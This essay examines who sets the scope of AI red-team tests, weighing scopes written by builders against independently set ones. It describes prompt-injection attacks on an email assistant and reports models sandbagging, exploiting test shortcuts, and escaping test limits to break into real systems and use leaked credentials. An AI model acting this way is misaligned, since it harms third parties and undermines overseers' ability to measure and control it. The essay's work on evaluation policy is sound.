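# Who decides what a red team tests: scopes written by a system's builders and scopes set independently

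## What a red-team scope is and who controls it

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system, or trying to make it misbehave, to find its flaws before others do. Computer security teams have used the method for decades, trying to break into networks and showing the owners where the testers got in. AI companies adopted it more recently to test language models and the products that contain them. A tester may try to get a chatbot to give dangerous instructions or reveal private data, or trick an assistant into working against the person it serves.

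A red team's scope is a written decision, made before the attacks begin, about what the testers will attack, which attackers they will imitate, and what methods, access and time they will have. Anything the scope rules out or doesn't mention is an exclusion. The organisation that made the system (the builder) often has a large say in the scope, even when the testers are outside evaluators, who work for a different organisation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that when an assessment draws on a builder's non-public information, the builder can substantially influence its timing, scope and publication, usually under contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

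### The parts of a scope

Suppose an online shop builds an assistant that answers customers' emails. It runs on a language model licensed from an AI company, and it can look up orders and issue refunds. The shop wants a red team to attack the assistant before launch.

Someone has to choose what the red team attacks. The testers could attack the language model alone, sending it text and reading its replies. They could attack the product, which adds the order database, the refund tool and whatever check stops unusually large payments. Or they could attack the whole company, including the clerk who can raise the refund limit and the manager who ought to read the fraud alerts. Results for one target do not carry over well to another. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that individually safe components can combine into an unsafe system, and that good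 controls can make a secure system out of insecure components. A shop could therefore lose no money even if its model is easily tricked, or lose money even if its model resists attack.

Brundage and his co-authors favour the widest target for companies that train the most capable models. They use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole from one component, and they note that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also favours a wide target, which would include the builder's development processes and incentives. The products have changed as well. OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations describes earlier tests that treated a model as a chatbot and judged one answer to one question, whereas current models use tools and keep track of information over many steps. The refund assistant is a modest example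 of the newer kind.

The shop must then decide which attackers the testers will imitate. The obvious one is a stranger with an email account, but it could also be a real customer who lies about a broken parcel or an employee with a grudge. There may be no attacker if the assistant misreads the refund policy and pays out to everyone. For attacks on AI companies themselves, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes matching the scope to the strength of the opponent, on a scale from OC3 (persistent non-state groups) to OC5 (nation-states with large resources). The level would determine the testers' expertise, the size of the team, the length of the engagement and how much internal code they see at the start. At OC5, the testers would get insider credentials and physical access to the building. A refund assistant doesn't need that, but the same variables apply on a smaller scale.

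A scope can also name the harms to test for, such as the assistant sending money to a thief, telling one customer where another lives, or promising compensation that the law does not require. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated, and found that some instructions never stated what would count as harmful while others listed categories with criteria for each. A list can narrow the testing. If the shop lists only "fraud" and "abusive language", a tester has little reason to look for leaked addresses. In the interviews behind *Organization Matters* (2025), one practitioner's team worked from a predetermined list of keywords, which limited the harms it assessed. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), on a public red-teaming exercise, repeats a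 common criticism that in-house testing favors the builder's own categories of harm over those that users might come up with.

Besides the harms to test for, a scope sets the methods testers may use. The shop may allow them to hide instructions in an email, which is called prompt injection, but forbid them to phone staff under a false name or flood the mail server. It may also require them to attack a copy of the system instead of the live one. That is often sensible, because a test refund on the live system moves real money, but a copy usually differs from the original in some way, so testers can miss flaws.

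Access can range from an ordinary email address to the assistant's standing instructions, logs and source code. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the minimum access in AEF-1, a 2025 standard for third-party evaluation, as open-ended queries to the system, ideally access to its internals as well, and enough computing power and time for exploratory work. Outside evaluators do not always get this much. The evaluator METR said it had "limited access to information about the model" for its preliminary tests of OpenAI's o3, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy organisation. METR also warned that its set-up was not robust to sandbagging, meaning that the model might have underperformed on purpose.

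Time and budget vary widely. The exercises that Feffer and his colleagues reviewed lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some stopped at a fixed number of queries, while others ran until new attempts yielded nothing further. Half an hour with the refund assistant would turn up the crude tricks, but probably not an attack that needs a month of friendly correspondence first.

The parties also need a rule for what counts as a successful attack. One wrongful refund might be enough, or the shop might care only about a trick that works most of the time. The testers and the shop may also disagree about whether an attack succeeded if the assistant approves a refund but the payment check blocks it. Testers often leave this judgement to software. A survey of 23 red-teaming resources by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found AI scorers in over half of the tools that run tests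 directly, and explicit provision for human scoring in none. Whoever sets up the scorer in effect decides what counts as a success.

The last part of a scope is reporting, which covers who receives the findings, in what detail, and whether anyone outside the organization sees them. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the risks it covered, the kind of user or attacker it assumed, and the contexts its results apply to. Feffer and his colleagues are stricter, holding that nobody can interpret red-teaming results without the instructions that produced them.

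They have some experimental support for this. They took five instruction texts from real exercises and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker then produced 100 attacks from each version against each of five models, or 22,500 attacks, with the attack algorithm and the judge held constant. The vaguest and the most specific descriptions of a harm both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Instructions with examples also led to more successful attacks, while instructions with explicit definitions of harm led to fewer. The finding on specificity is firmer because the experimenters varied specificity directly. Length, examples and definitions varied together across only five source texts, so their separate effects are harder to determine, and human testers may respond differently from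 an AI attacker. Still, two teams with the same target and budget could report different findings because their instructions differ.

### How a threat model bounds a test

A threat model states who might cause harm, by what means, and with what aim. According to CSET, it influences every other choice in a red-teaming exercise, and it determines which tests are allowed and how to judge what the system does.

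One of CSET's examples is close to the refund assistant. A company's AI assistant can read, write and send emails and has access to private data. Attackers who know something about how it works send a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and sends out the company's data to the attackers. A possible defence is for the assistant to ignore such instructions and alert a human. The shop's version would replace the data with a refund and leave the rest unchanged. With this threat model, the testers know to focus on hidden instructions and to count a refund to the wrong card, but not a clumsy reply, as a failure.

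A scope also determines what a red team leaves untested, which limits what its results can show. CSET notes that testing an assistant with a tool designed for hidden-instruction attacks reveals little about the risk that the assistant destroys digital infrastructure with no attacker involved, because the people and the harm are different. CSET also gives the example of a bank that hires a red team to test its vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope. If it fears a smooth talker who persuades a clerk to open the door, it gives the team personnel files, and lockpicks would only arouse suspicion. A team that fails to open the vault with lockpicks has produced evidence about burglars, which the bank could easily mistake for evidence about the vault's security in general.

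### Rules of engagement

Security testers have an established way of writing down such choices, because attacking someone's network without permission is ordinarily a crime. *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the term as the "detailed guidelines and constraints" on a security test. The parties set these rules before the test starts, and the rules authorize the team to carry out the listed activities without asking again.

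NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* describes what goes into the document. The testers and the security staff of the host (the organisation whose systems are under attack) develop an assessment plan together. It lists the systems that the testers may touch and, by name and network address, those they may not. The guide's example of an exclusion is a payroll database that the host considers too critical for a particular kind of test. If part of the system sits on another company's network, that company usually has to consent in writing. For the refund assistant, this would involve the AI company behind the model and probably the payment processor. The plan must leave no room for interpretation about which activities are prohibited. It also covers working hours, the handling of sensitive data and what to do if the testers break something or discover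 a real intruder. If a question about scope comes up during the test, the testers and the host's contact person meet to settle it.

Guidance differs on whether to handle the scope together with the rules of engagement. NIST includes the scope in its template for those rules. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions* recommends a scoping meeting on what to test and separate meetings for the rules and the price, to keep the discussions from becoming muddled.

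Sinha and her colleagues compare AI red teaming with this tradition, drawing on 99 published papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber ones, and find several gaps in AI practice. AI red teams seldom write an explicit threat model or imitate a realistic adversary. Many study the model alone and overlook easier routes to the same result, as when researchers work hard to extract from a chatbot something that a web search would have found. Hosts and testers lack agreed rules of engagement and procedures for disclosing flaws, so neither can easily hold the other to account. The tools are mostly research code that nobody maintains. The AI papers reported no pre-engagement stage, when a host and a red team would agree on a scope. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component.

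That comparison probably overstates the gap somewhat, because a researcher who publishes a new attack on a public model has no host to negotiate with, and a company that does negotiate has little reason to write a paper about it. The paper also acknowledges the opposing view that AI differs enough from ordinary software for cyber procedures to impose the wrong structure on it.

In the cyber tradition, the host and the red team agree on the scope, but the host has more control over it. According to Sinha and her colleagues, the host defines the scope, the desired outcomes and the threats that matter most, while the red team contributes its experience and then puts the host's goals first. This suits a host that buys a test for its own information, because the host itself suffers if it leaves out something important. Brundage and his co-authors have a different use in mind, in which users, insurers,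 investors and governments rely on the findings although they had no part in the agreement.

### Six decisions that can come apart

A red-team test involves six decisions or roles: picking the target, writing the scope, paying, granting access, carrying out the test and publishing the results. People often call a test independent because outsiders carried it out, though that is only one of the six. The table shows three ways the shop's assistant might be tested.

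| Decision | Shop tests it in-house | Shop hires a security firm | Public laboratory tests it with the shop's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the target | Shop | Shop | Laboratory |
| Writes the scope | Shop | Shop | Laboratory |
| Does the testing | Shop | Security firm | Laboratory |
| Pays | Shop | Shop | Government |
| Grants access | Shop | Shop | Shop |
| Publishes | Shop | Shop | Laboratory |

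In the middle column, every tester is an outsider, but the builder still sets the scope. The security firm may be skilled and scrupulous, but it will look where the shop asked it to look. The testing in the right-hand column is not fully independent either, because the laboratory sees only what the shop lets it see.

Adan and her colleagues distinguish design authority (who chooses the targets, tasks and measures) from infrastructure authority (who controls the computing power, money and model access a test needs). They applied the distinction to twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the work, and no record shows Kenya running a model. They call the opposite arrangement,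 in which an institute runs tests that others designed, "execution without design". In the African projects, evaluators who designed a test without controlling its resources never achieved more than partial independence. The study relied on public documents, so it would have missed any undocumented role.

The party that pays for a red team need not be the system's builder. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, a blog post by the audit firm BABL AI, says that the general assurance standard ISAE 3000 distinguishes the party responsible for the thing under examination from the party that commissions the work, which may be a regulator. In AI, the same party usually fills both roles. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes two common arrangements, in which an AI company either opts in to an evaluation or commissions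 and pays for one, and concludes that the company controls the terms in both.

How many of the six should be independent depends partly on the purpose of the test. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI companies, lists several uses of third-party assessment, including confirming a builder's safety claims, making the method more independent and supplying missing expertise. An evaluator checking a particular claim has to accept the target that comes with it, but one asked whether the refund assistant is safe to launch has no such reason to accept a given target.

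### Conflict of interest, and three kinds of independence

A conflict of interest is a position in which someone's duty to find problems competes with an interest in not finding them, whether or not they act on that interest. The term does not imply bad faith. NIST's guide gives the example of an employee who conducts a formal assessment and is also responsible for fixing any problems found. Even if that employee is honest, each finding adds to their own workload.

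The shop's product manager is in this position if she writes the scope and her bonus depends on the launch date. So is the security firm if it hopes for next year's contract. Brundage and his co-authors describe a "structural" conflict at AI companies, which have to judge whether their own systems are too risky to release while they compete on speed. They also mention internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope or approve a release early. An organisation chart or a contract can show that someone has a conflict of interest, but it is much harder to establish whether the conflict changed a particular scope, since a builder without one would also leave things out for lack of time.

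Independence in scoping can mean three different things, and writers on the subject do not always specify which they intend.

A scope is set independently when someone outside the builder's organization writes it. An outside laboratory might decide to test the shop's refund clerks as well as its assistant. The shop could not veto that scope, though it could still refuse access.

Under independent approval, the builder still writes the scope, but a reviewer with no stake in the launch reads the draft and its exclusions before testing starts. This scoping review differs from the more common practice of reviewing a builder's evidence after the tests. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood, classes METR's review of a sabotage risk report by Anthropic as the later kind of review, which he distinguishes from tests that generate new facts. A reviewer who arrives after the tests can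 criticise an exclusion but cannot get the missing test run in time. The value of approval also depends on whether the reviewer can withhold it and whether the draft shows what it omits. If the shop's draft never mentioned the refund clerks, for example, a reviewer who read only the draft would not know to object.

The third sense is freedom within the scope. The shop fixes the target and the ten days available, and the testers choose their own attacks and follow up whatever looks promising. Brundage and his co-authors ask for something close to this when they argue that auditors should define their own measures and adjust the scope as issues emerge, although adjusting the scope goes beyond freedom within a fixed one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on outside evaluators who work inside a builder's organisation, describes protections for both sides. Clear access rights, written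 down beforehand, make it harder for the builder to restrict access during a review or to block questions about a worrying finding. Logs of the evaluators' activity guard against "scope creep", in which they go into systems beyond the agreed review. If a tester at the shop followed a suspicious refund from the assistant into the payroll system, the shop would call that scope creep, even though the tester might consider it the most useful part of the engagement.

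## The case for letting builders write the scope

A shop may have good reasons to keep testers out of its payroll system. It knows which systems are fragile, it needs results on the refund assistant before launch, and its managers will have to answer to the clerks if a tester wipes out their wages. AI companies give similar reasons for writing the scope of their own red teams. OpenAI has published its procedure in some detail, so readers can see which decisions the company keeps and which it shares.

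### How OpenAI sets up an external red team

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a practice that began with the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. A campaign starts with the open questions about a model and the threat models that testers should consider. OpenAI's staff set priorities based on early test results, past trouble with the company's content rules, and expected uses. Ideally, they pair each area with a starting hypothesis about "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what". Internal teams generally make these initial choices because they have seen the early results and know how the company developed the model. Outside testers can then sharpen or widen the areas using their own expertise and findings.

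OpenAI's testing priorities determine whom it invites to red team. For GPT-4 it prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous and power-seeking behaviour, while for DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misleading images and bias. It may also vary the group by education, age, gender, location and language.

The company then chooses which version of the system the testers receive. Testers can learn different things from each version, as Ahmad and colleagues show in their discussion of the trade-offs.

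| Version the testers receive | What they can learn | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased, no safeguards | Early capabilities | How safe the product will be; the model may also be awkward to use and seem weaker than it is |
| Unreleased, some safeguards | Whether the model refuses harmful requests | How safe the final product will be |
| Unreleased, safeguards on model and system | Whether the wider safeguards hold | Possibly the policy enforcement and detection that run after release |
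| Released product | How the whole system performs, enforcement included | Any flaw in time to fix it before users have access |

Testers also need instructions and an interface. In exploratory work, they often get open-ended instructions that let them test as they choose. In more structured work, OpenAI may specify the domains, the threat models and how testers present their findings. A chat interface like ChatGPT's encourages exploration, while a data-labelling screen leads testers through set tasks.

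Testers usually record each finding in a set format, with the prompt, the response, a category and a severity rating. OpenAI's staff then decide whether an existing policy covers the example and whether the model broke that policy. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one. Many of the prompts become seeds for automated tests of later models.

OpenAI's staff make the final decision at every step, but outsiders can influence which areas are tested and, in exploratory work, choose their own attacks. Testers used that freedom to find that GPT-4o's speech mode sometimes imitated the voice of the person talking to it, which OpenAI counts as a newly discovered risk.

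### What OpenAI changed after 2024

Later documents give outsiders more freedom over methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of outside work: independent evaluations, in which outside teams apply their own methods; reviews of OpenAI's methods; and sessions in which subject experts try the model on realistic tasks. For GPT-5, OpenAI coordinated independent evaluations in areas such as long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity. Some evaluators could read the model's written reasoning, which helps them spot a model that underperforms on purpose.

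The same post uses "red teaming" more narrowly than the 2024 paper did. In 2024, discovering new risks came first among four goals. A year later, OpenAI described red teaming as a way to stress-test particular safeguards and classed open-ended work as independent evaluation. A reader who sees that a model "passed red teaming" therefore needs to know which meaning applies.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) says evaluators should state the claim they are testing, which is usually about the most a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or how it compares with other models. They should also describe the budget, the harness (the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and retries), and how they looked for distortions. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 shows why the last item matters. METR first estimated that the model could handle tasks of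 roughly 13 hours, but human reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

In its playbook, OpenAI advises evaluators on drawing out a model's best performance and asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. It doesn't say who should choose the claim being tested, so an evaluator could follow every recommendation while testing a claim that OpenAI had picked.

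In September 2026 Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside safety experts, wrote a document inviting assessors to "challenge our assumptions", Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Assessors would work during training as well as before release. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists the four areas open to them: OpenAI's safety cases (structured arguments that the company manages a risk adequately), its safeguards, dangerous capabilities, and serious incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions. The two sides must define each request and agree on it. Companies would have time to fix problems that assessors found before the findings were published, and could ask for redactions. OpenAI announced its first agreements of this kind, with four organisations, in November. Outsiders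 now have access to more stages of development than in 2024 and can question the company's reasoning as well as its model, but OpenAI still draws up the list of areas.

### When the Frontier Model Forum wants outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 report describes practice across its member companies, where outside evaluators have more freedom in some kinds of assessment than in others. In confirmation, an outsider re-runs the developer's tests, reviews its methods, or traces the argument from results to safety conclusions. In robustness work, the outsider uses different methods, such as an open-ended study or an adversarial test of the safeguards. In supplementation, the outsider adds to the developer's own team. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test for the company's internal use.

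Developers decide when and how deeply to engage an assessor, aiming for the moments "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Outside assessment complements the internal process without replacing it, and assessors should get only the minimum information they need. The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, while a model close to one might also benefit from robustness testing. But the developer's internal teams normally measure how close a model is. If they underestimate how close it is, they may also conclude that outside assessors don't need to bring a different method.

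The Forum, an industry body, also accepts that an agreed scope can define a test too tightly. It credits adversarial testing with exposing weaknesses that "prescribed testing based on a priori agreement might miss". It would let the testers choose the attacks, while the developer still decides when testing takes place.

### Five reasons to trust the builder with the scope

Builders know how their systems work and where they have failed before. In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the company gave the testers unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models without some of their guardrails, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. OpenAI also switched off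 the system that bans suspicious accounts, which would otherwise have locked the testers out. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built new test configurations from each round of results. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, including failures that an attacker without such help would have struggled to find.

Builders can use past failures in the same way. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against its automated attacker, GPT-Red, which easily defeats the company's earlier models with prompt injection.

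These are OpenAI's own accounts of its successes, though the UK AISI work is detailed enough to be persuasive evidence that inside knowledge is valuable. It is less persuasive evidence that builders should write the scope, since OpenAI evidently could pass that knowledge to outsiders. OpenAI did write one part of that scope, because the testers were looking for biological misuse as OpenAI's policies define it.

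A bounded question also has an answer that someone can use. A request to find out whether a model is dangerous has no natural stopping point. In one set of UK AISI cyber tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (small units of text) improved performance by up to 59%, and it was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI points out that such a score describes a model under one harness and one budget, not the most the model can do. Somebody has to specify the attacker and the budget before a manager can act on the result.

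OpenAI set the scope of its own tests before releasing gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and alter. It tested whether a malicious actor could retrain the model to reach "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity, a threshold in the company's own rules for matching safeguards to capabilities. The experiments needed infrastructure that few outsiders have, so OpenAI ran them and asked outside assessors to review the methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. But a reviewer who worried about a harm that the company's thresholds don't cover, such as fraud, would have had no experiment to comment on.

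A red team can find serious weaknesses even if the builder limits what it tests. When UK AISI attacked GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, it used malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied and found a single attack pattern that worked across all of them.

Loose limits on a test can hurt people who never agreed to it. OpenAI (2026) describes two such cases from the summer of 2026. In late July, UK AISI told AI agents to break into a simulated network and gave them live internet access so they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model reused an access token that another company's agent had left exposed and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it made a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet. The agents had a list of permitted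 targets but no instructions on how they could use the internet, and UK AISI thinks the lack of instructions may have contributed.

The second case involved Irregular, a security firm that tests models for OpenAI. A configuration error connected a supposedly isolated exercise to the internet, and the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. The model broke into the real website and used credentials it found there. OpenAI has promised to review how it agrees on scope, internet access and stop conditions with its testers.

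A company whose model is about to run without its usual safeguards has a good claim to a say in the test conditions, though it would not necessarily set them better than an independent party would. Earlier in July, OpenAI's own evaluation ended with its models inside the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI (2026) had to bring in advisers to work out the effect on other third parties. All these cases support setting precise limits in the scope, whoever writes it.

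Some details are secret or would be dangerous to reveal. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a little-known jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, could speed up misuse. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked experts to work through their own biological scenarios with a version of the model that answers any request, and to score how much it would help a novice. The company could hardly publish that model or the full transcripts. A scope that listed the weakest safeguards would also help an attacker.

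Confidentiality covers much more than hazardous material, however. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the testers' own work product and the terms of the agreement. Testers need written approval before they publish. Assessors may therefore be unable to tell the public what they agreed not to examine. The danger of a leak is a good reason to restrict who reads a scope. But UK AISI's access to unreleased safeguards suggests that outsiders can read scopes, and perhaps write them, even though each extra person with access adds some security risk.

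Finally, the builder stays responsible for the result. Testers report their findings and leave, and the company has to decide whether to release the product. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. In August 2026 OpenAI announced preliminary evidence that its coming model Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the level above High. This made its work on monitoring and containment more urgent, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). No outside tester could have done that work. Defenders of builder-written scopes conclude that the company should decide what it needs to know. The company should certainly be able to ask its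 own questions, but its responsibility for the result is a weaker reason to stop others from adding to them.

### The builder's incentive to find flaws

Much of this case depends on the claim that builders want testers to find flaws before attackers do, because breaches cost them money in repairs, lost customers and lawsuits. If that is true, a conflict of interest in scoping matters little, because the builder and the public both want the flaws found.

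The claim has good support in product security. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. CAISI then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the whole sequence worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI took part voluntarily and fixed the flaws within one business day.

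A made-up example shows when the reasoning works. Suppose testing one attack path on the shop's refund assistant costs $10,000, there is a 5% chance that someone will use the path in the coming year, and the test would reliably lead to a cheap fix. If an attack would cost the shop $400,000 in false refunds, the shop's expected loss is 5% of that, or $20,000, and the test is worth buying. Now suppose the attack instead exposes customers' home addresses, costing the shop $60,000 and the customers $340,000. The total harm is the same, but the shop's expected loss is only $3,000. A shop that counted only its own money would leave this path out of the scope, even if it had no wish to hide a flaw.

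Much of the damage from the Hugging Face breach fell on a company that had no part in setting up the evaluation. Courts can make the builder pay for some of that damage. In November 2026, about four months after the breach, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and that the company put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company that expects such suits has more reason to test for harm to others, but a possible judgment some years away probably affects its planning less than this month's costs.

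A launch date makes that imbalance worse, because the losses from delay are immediate and nearly certain, while the losses from a missed flaw are neither. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had considerably shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Shorter reviews may be no worse if more of the testing is automated, and the company's framework does rely on automated tests. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not rise. The staff who judge whether it has risen work for OpenAI, which wants to keep up with its rivals.

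A builder's incentive to test thoroughly is weakest when a finding would trigger an expensive duty. In the frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes, a model that crosses a capability threshold requires safeguards and further risk assessment. Fixing a software bug gives a company a better product, but learning that its model is over a threshold brings expense and perhaps a delay, which the company could avoid by testing lightly. If ten times the budget can raise a score by half or more, a modest budget can keep a model under a threshold without anyone falsifying a result. OpenAI recognises the problem in its playbook, which treats avoidable weak testing as a failure of measurement and asks evaluators to say when a result is only a lower bound.

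The Astra announcement is some evidence against the cynical reading, because OpenAI volunteered a finding that clearly hurt it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any large training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Such a rule would make it harder to benefit from not testing, but it would also make a bad finding more damaging, and so increase the temptation to choose a scope that avoids one. Still, Astra is a single disclosure, by a company under heavy scrutiny after Hugging Face, and outsiders cannot count the tests that a builder never ran.

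OpenAI's own paper does not assume that the incentive is enough. Ahmad and colleagues list independent assessment as one of the four purposes of external red teaming, and say it strengthens trust by "reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest". They don't apply this point to the choice of areas to test, which they leave first to internal teams. But a conflict of interest that can affect how an employee judges a worrying answer can also affect which questions the employee puts on the list, and outside testers correct for that only if they can add their own questions. Ahmad and colleagues allow this at the company's discretion. They also say that red teaming needs thresholds set by someone outside the company and a way to hold the company accountable for the risks that testers find.

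## The case for letting outsiders write the scope

Critics of builder-written scopes object to letting the company decide what outside testers ask. Their argument starts from the limits of what a test result can show, and it doesn't require suspecting OpenAI.

### How a scope can settle a result

A red team can prove that a system has a flaw but not that it has none, because there may be flaws in whatever the testers didn't try. CSET (2025), summarising a workshop on AI testing that it held in December 2024, recommends treating red-teaming results as a snapshot of what can happen under particular conditions, and says people often mistake them for a guarantee. Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024), in *Red Teaming AI*, give the example of a system that appears not to discriminate because looking for discrimination wasn't on the red team's agenda.

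Suppose the shop's refund assistant has twenty attack paths, of which two work, and the budget covers eighteen. If the shop chose the two to drop at random, the chance of dropping both working paths would be 1 in 190, and competent testers would nearly always find something. A manager who knew which two worked could guarantee a clean result by dropping them, without interfering with the test itself. The shop could hire an excellent security firm, give it full access to the other eighteen paths and publish its accurate report unedited.

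Few managers are that cynical. A more typical one drops the two paths because she thinks they are far-fetched. One of them, for example, is an attack through the clerk who can raise the refund limit. But the shop probably left those paths undefended for the same reason, so her honest choice has much the same effect as the cynical one.

The arithmetic is the same whoever writes the scope, since an outsider could also leave out the two working paths. The case for outsiders also depends on showing that they have less reason to avoid the weak spots or are less likely to overlook them. The builder's motives are open to dispute, as the Astra disclosure shows, but even a company with no conflict of interest can overlook a weak spot.

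### Blind spots in an honest company

People who design a system make assumptions about who will use it, in which language and for what. If the same people, or colleagues who think as they do, then decide what to test, those assumptions carry over into the test. Engineers call a related problem common cause failure, in which one event defeats several protections at once. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where a tsunami disabled the external power lines, emergency generators and backup batteries, which the designers had expected not to fail together.

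Ee and colleagues conclude that protections should fail independently. They apply this to identifying risks too, and want several independent teams and an adversarial check on the first team's analysis. Similarly, a careful design and a careful red team are closer to one protection than two if both rest on the same picture of the user. According to CSET, this happens because a company that organises a red-teaming exercise is predicting how its model will affect the world, and those predictions influence who joins the team, which scenarios the team tests and what the company does afterwards.

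Direct evidence of such blind spots is limited. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 South Koreans who had studied at universities outside Seoul and had faced the prejudice that such people are less able. The participants drew on their experiences of discrimination to find ways to elicit biased answers from language models. The stereotype is a good test case because it passes for a fair judgement of merit, so people who haven't faced it can easily miss it. But all 20 participants belonged to the stereotyped group, so the study can't show what a company's testers would have missed.

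In an earlier experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, members of the stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than other people did. This evidence is more about judging failures than about finding them, but it still bears on the scope because the scope determines who judges.

A company can answer part of the argument while still writing the scope itself. Victoria Westerhoff, who leads Microsoft's AI red team, told a workshop in October 2024 that her team works with people across the company and with outside experts on particular harms, according to the blog Freedom to Tinker. This helps with harms the company already has in mind. An expert on eating disorders would see problems in a diet chatbot that its engineers miss, but a company that never thought of eating disorders won't invite one. *Reality Check* (2025) similarly argues for letting the general public take part,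 because ordinary people use products in ways that expert red teamers may not anticipate.

### What the proponents ask for

Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that runs public tests of AI systems, gave the keynote at the workshop where Westerhoff spoke. She said companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", which she thought could bias the results and make them hard to apply outside the test setting. She called for more trained outside evaluators and legal protection for them.

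She gives more detailed proposals in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, written with Uma Kalkar and two others. The evaluator would write a plan before testing begins, stating the question, the version of the system, its intended use, the people it affects, the proposed methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion. Any later change would need a written justification. The final record would list what the review excluded and how each exclusion limits the findings. If the company withheld something essential, the evaluator could report that the evidence was insufficient, so refusing access would not produce a favorable result. An oversight body would check that the evaluator's requests were proportionate. Lawmakers, not the evaluator, would decide which risks deserve regulation.

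Ee and colleagues asked NIST to recommend that developers give third parties "adequate authority to determine the methods and scope of model evaluation", along with access, expertise and resources. They expected developers to keep most of the responsibility for safety and to continue testing in-house. Outsiders would verify the developer's claims and look for what it had missed, so their scope would add to the developer's own.

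Fazelpour and colleagues are more concerned with public legitimacy. They want companies to explain how they chose the targets, testers and standard of success, and "at least in some cases" they want democratic input into those choices, though they don't say how the public would give it. They also warn against overly prescriptive lists of targets, which an outsider could write as easily as a builder. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, adds the question of whether such exercises protect the public or merely use it as a resource.

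Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority over an evaluation. Framework authority is the power to set its rules, including what counts as harm, which measures and automated scorers to use, and how to analyse the results. Content authority is the power to contribute tasks, data or languages within rules that someone else has set. Chowdhury and IAPS both want outsiders to have framework authority. Under OpenAI's 2024 procedure, testers mostly get something closer to content authority.

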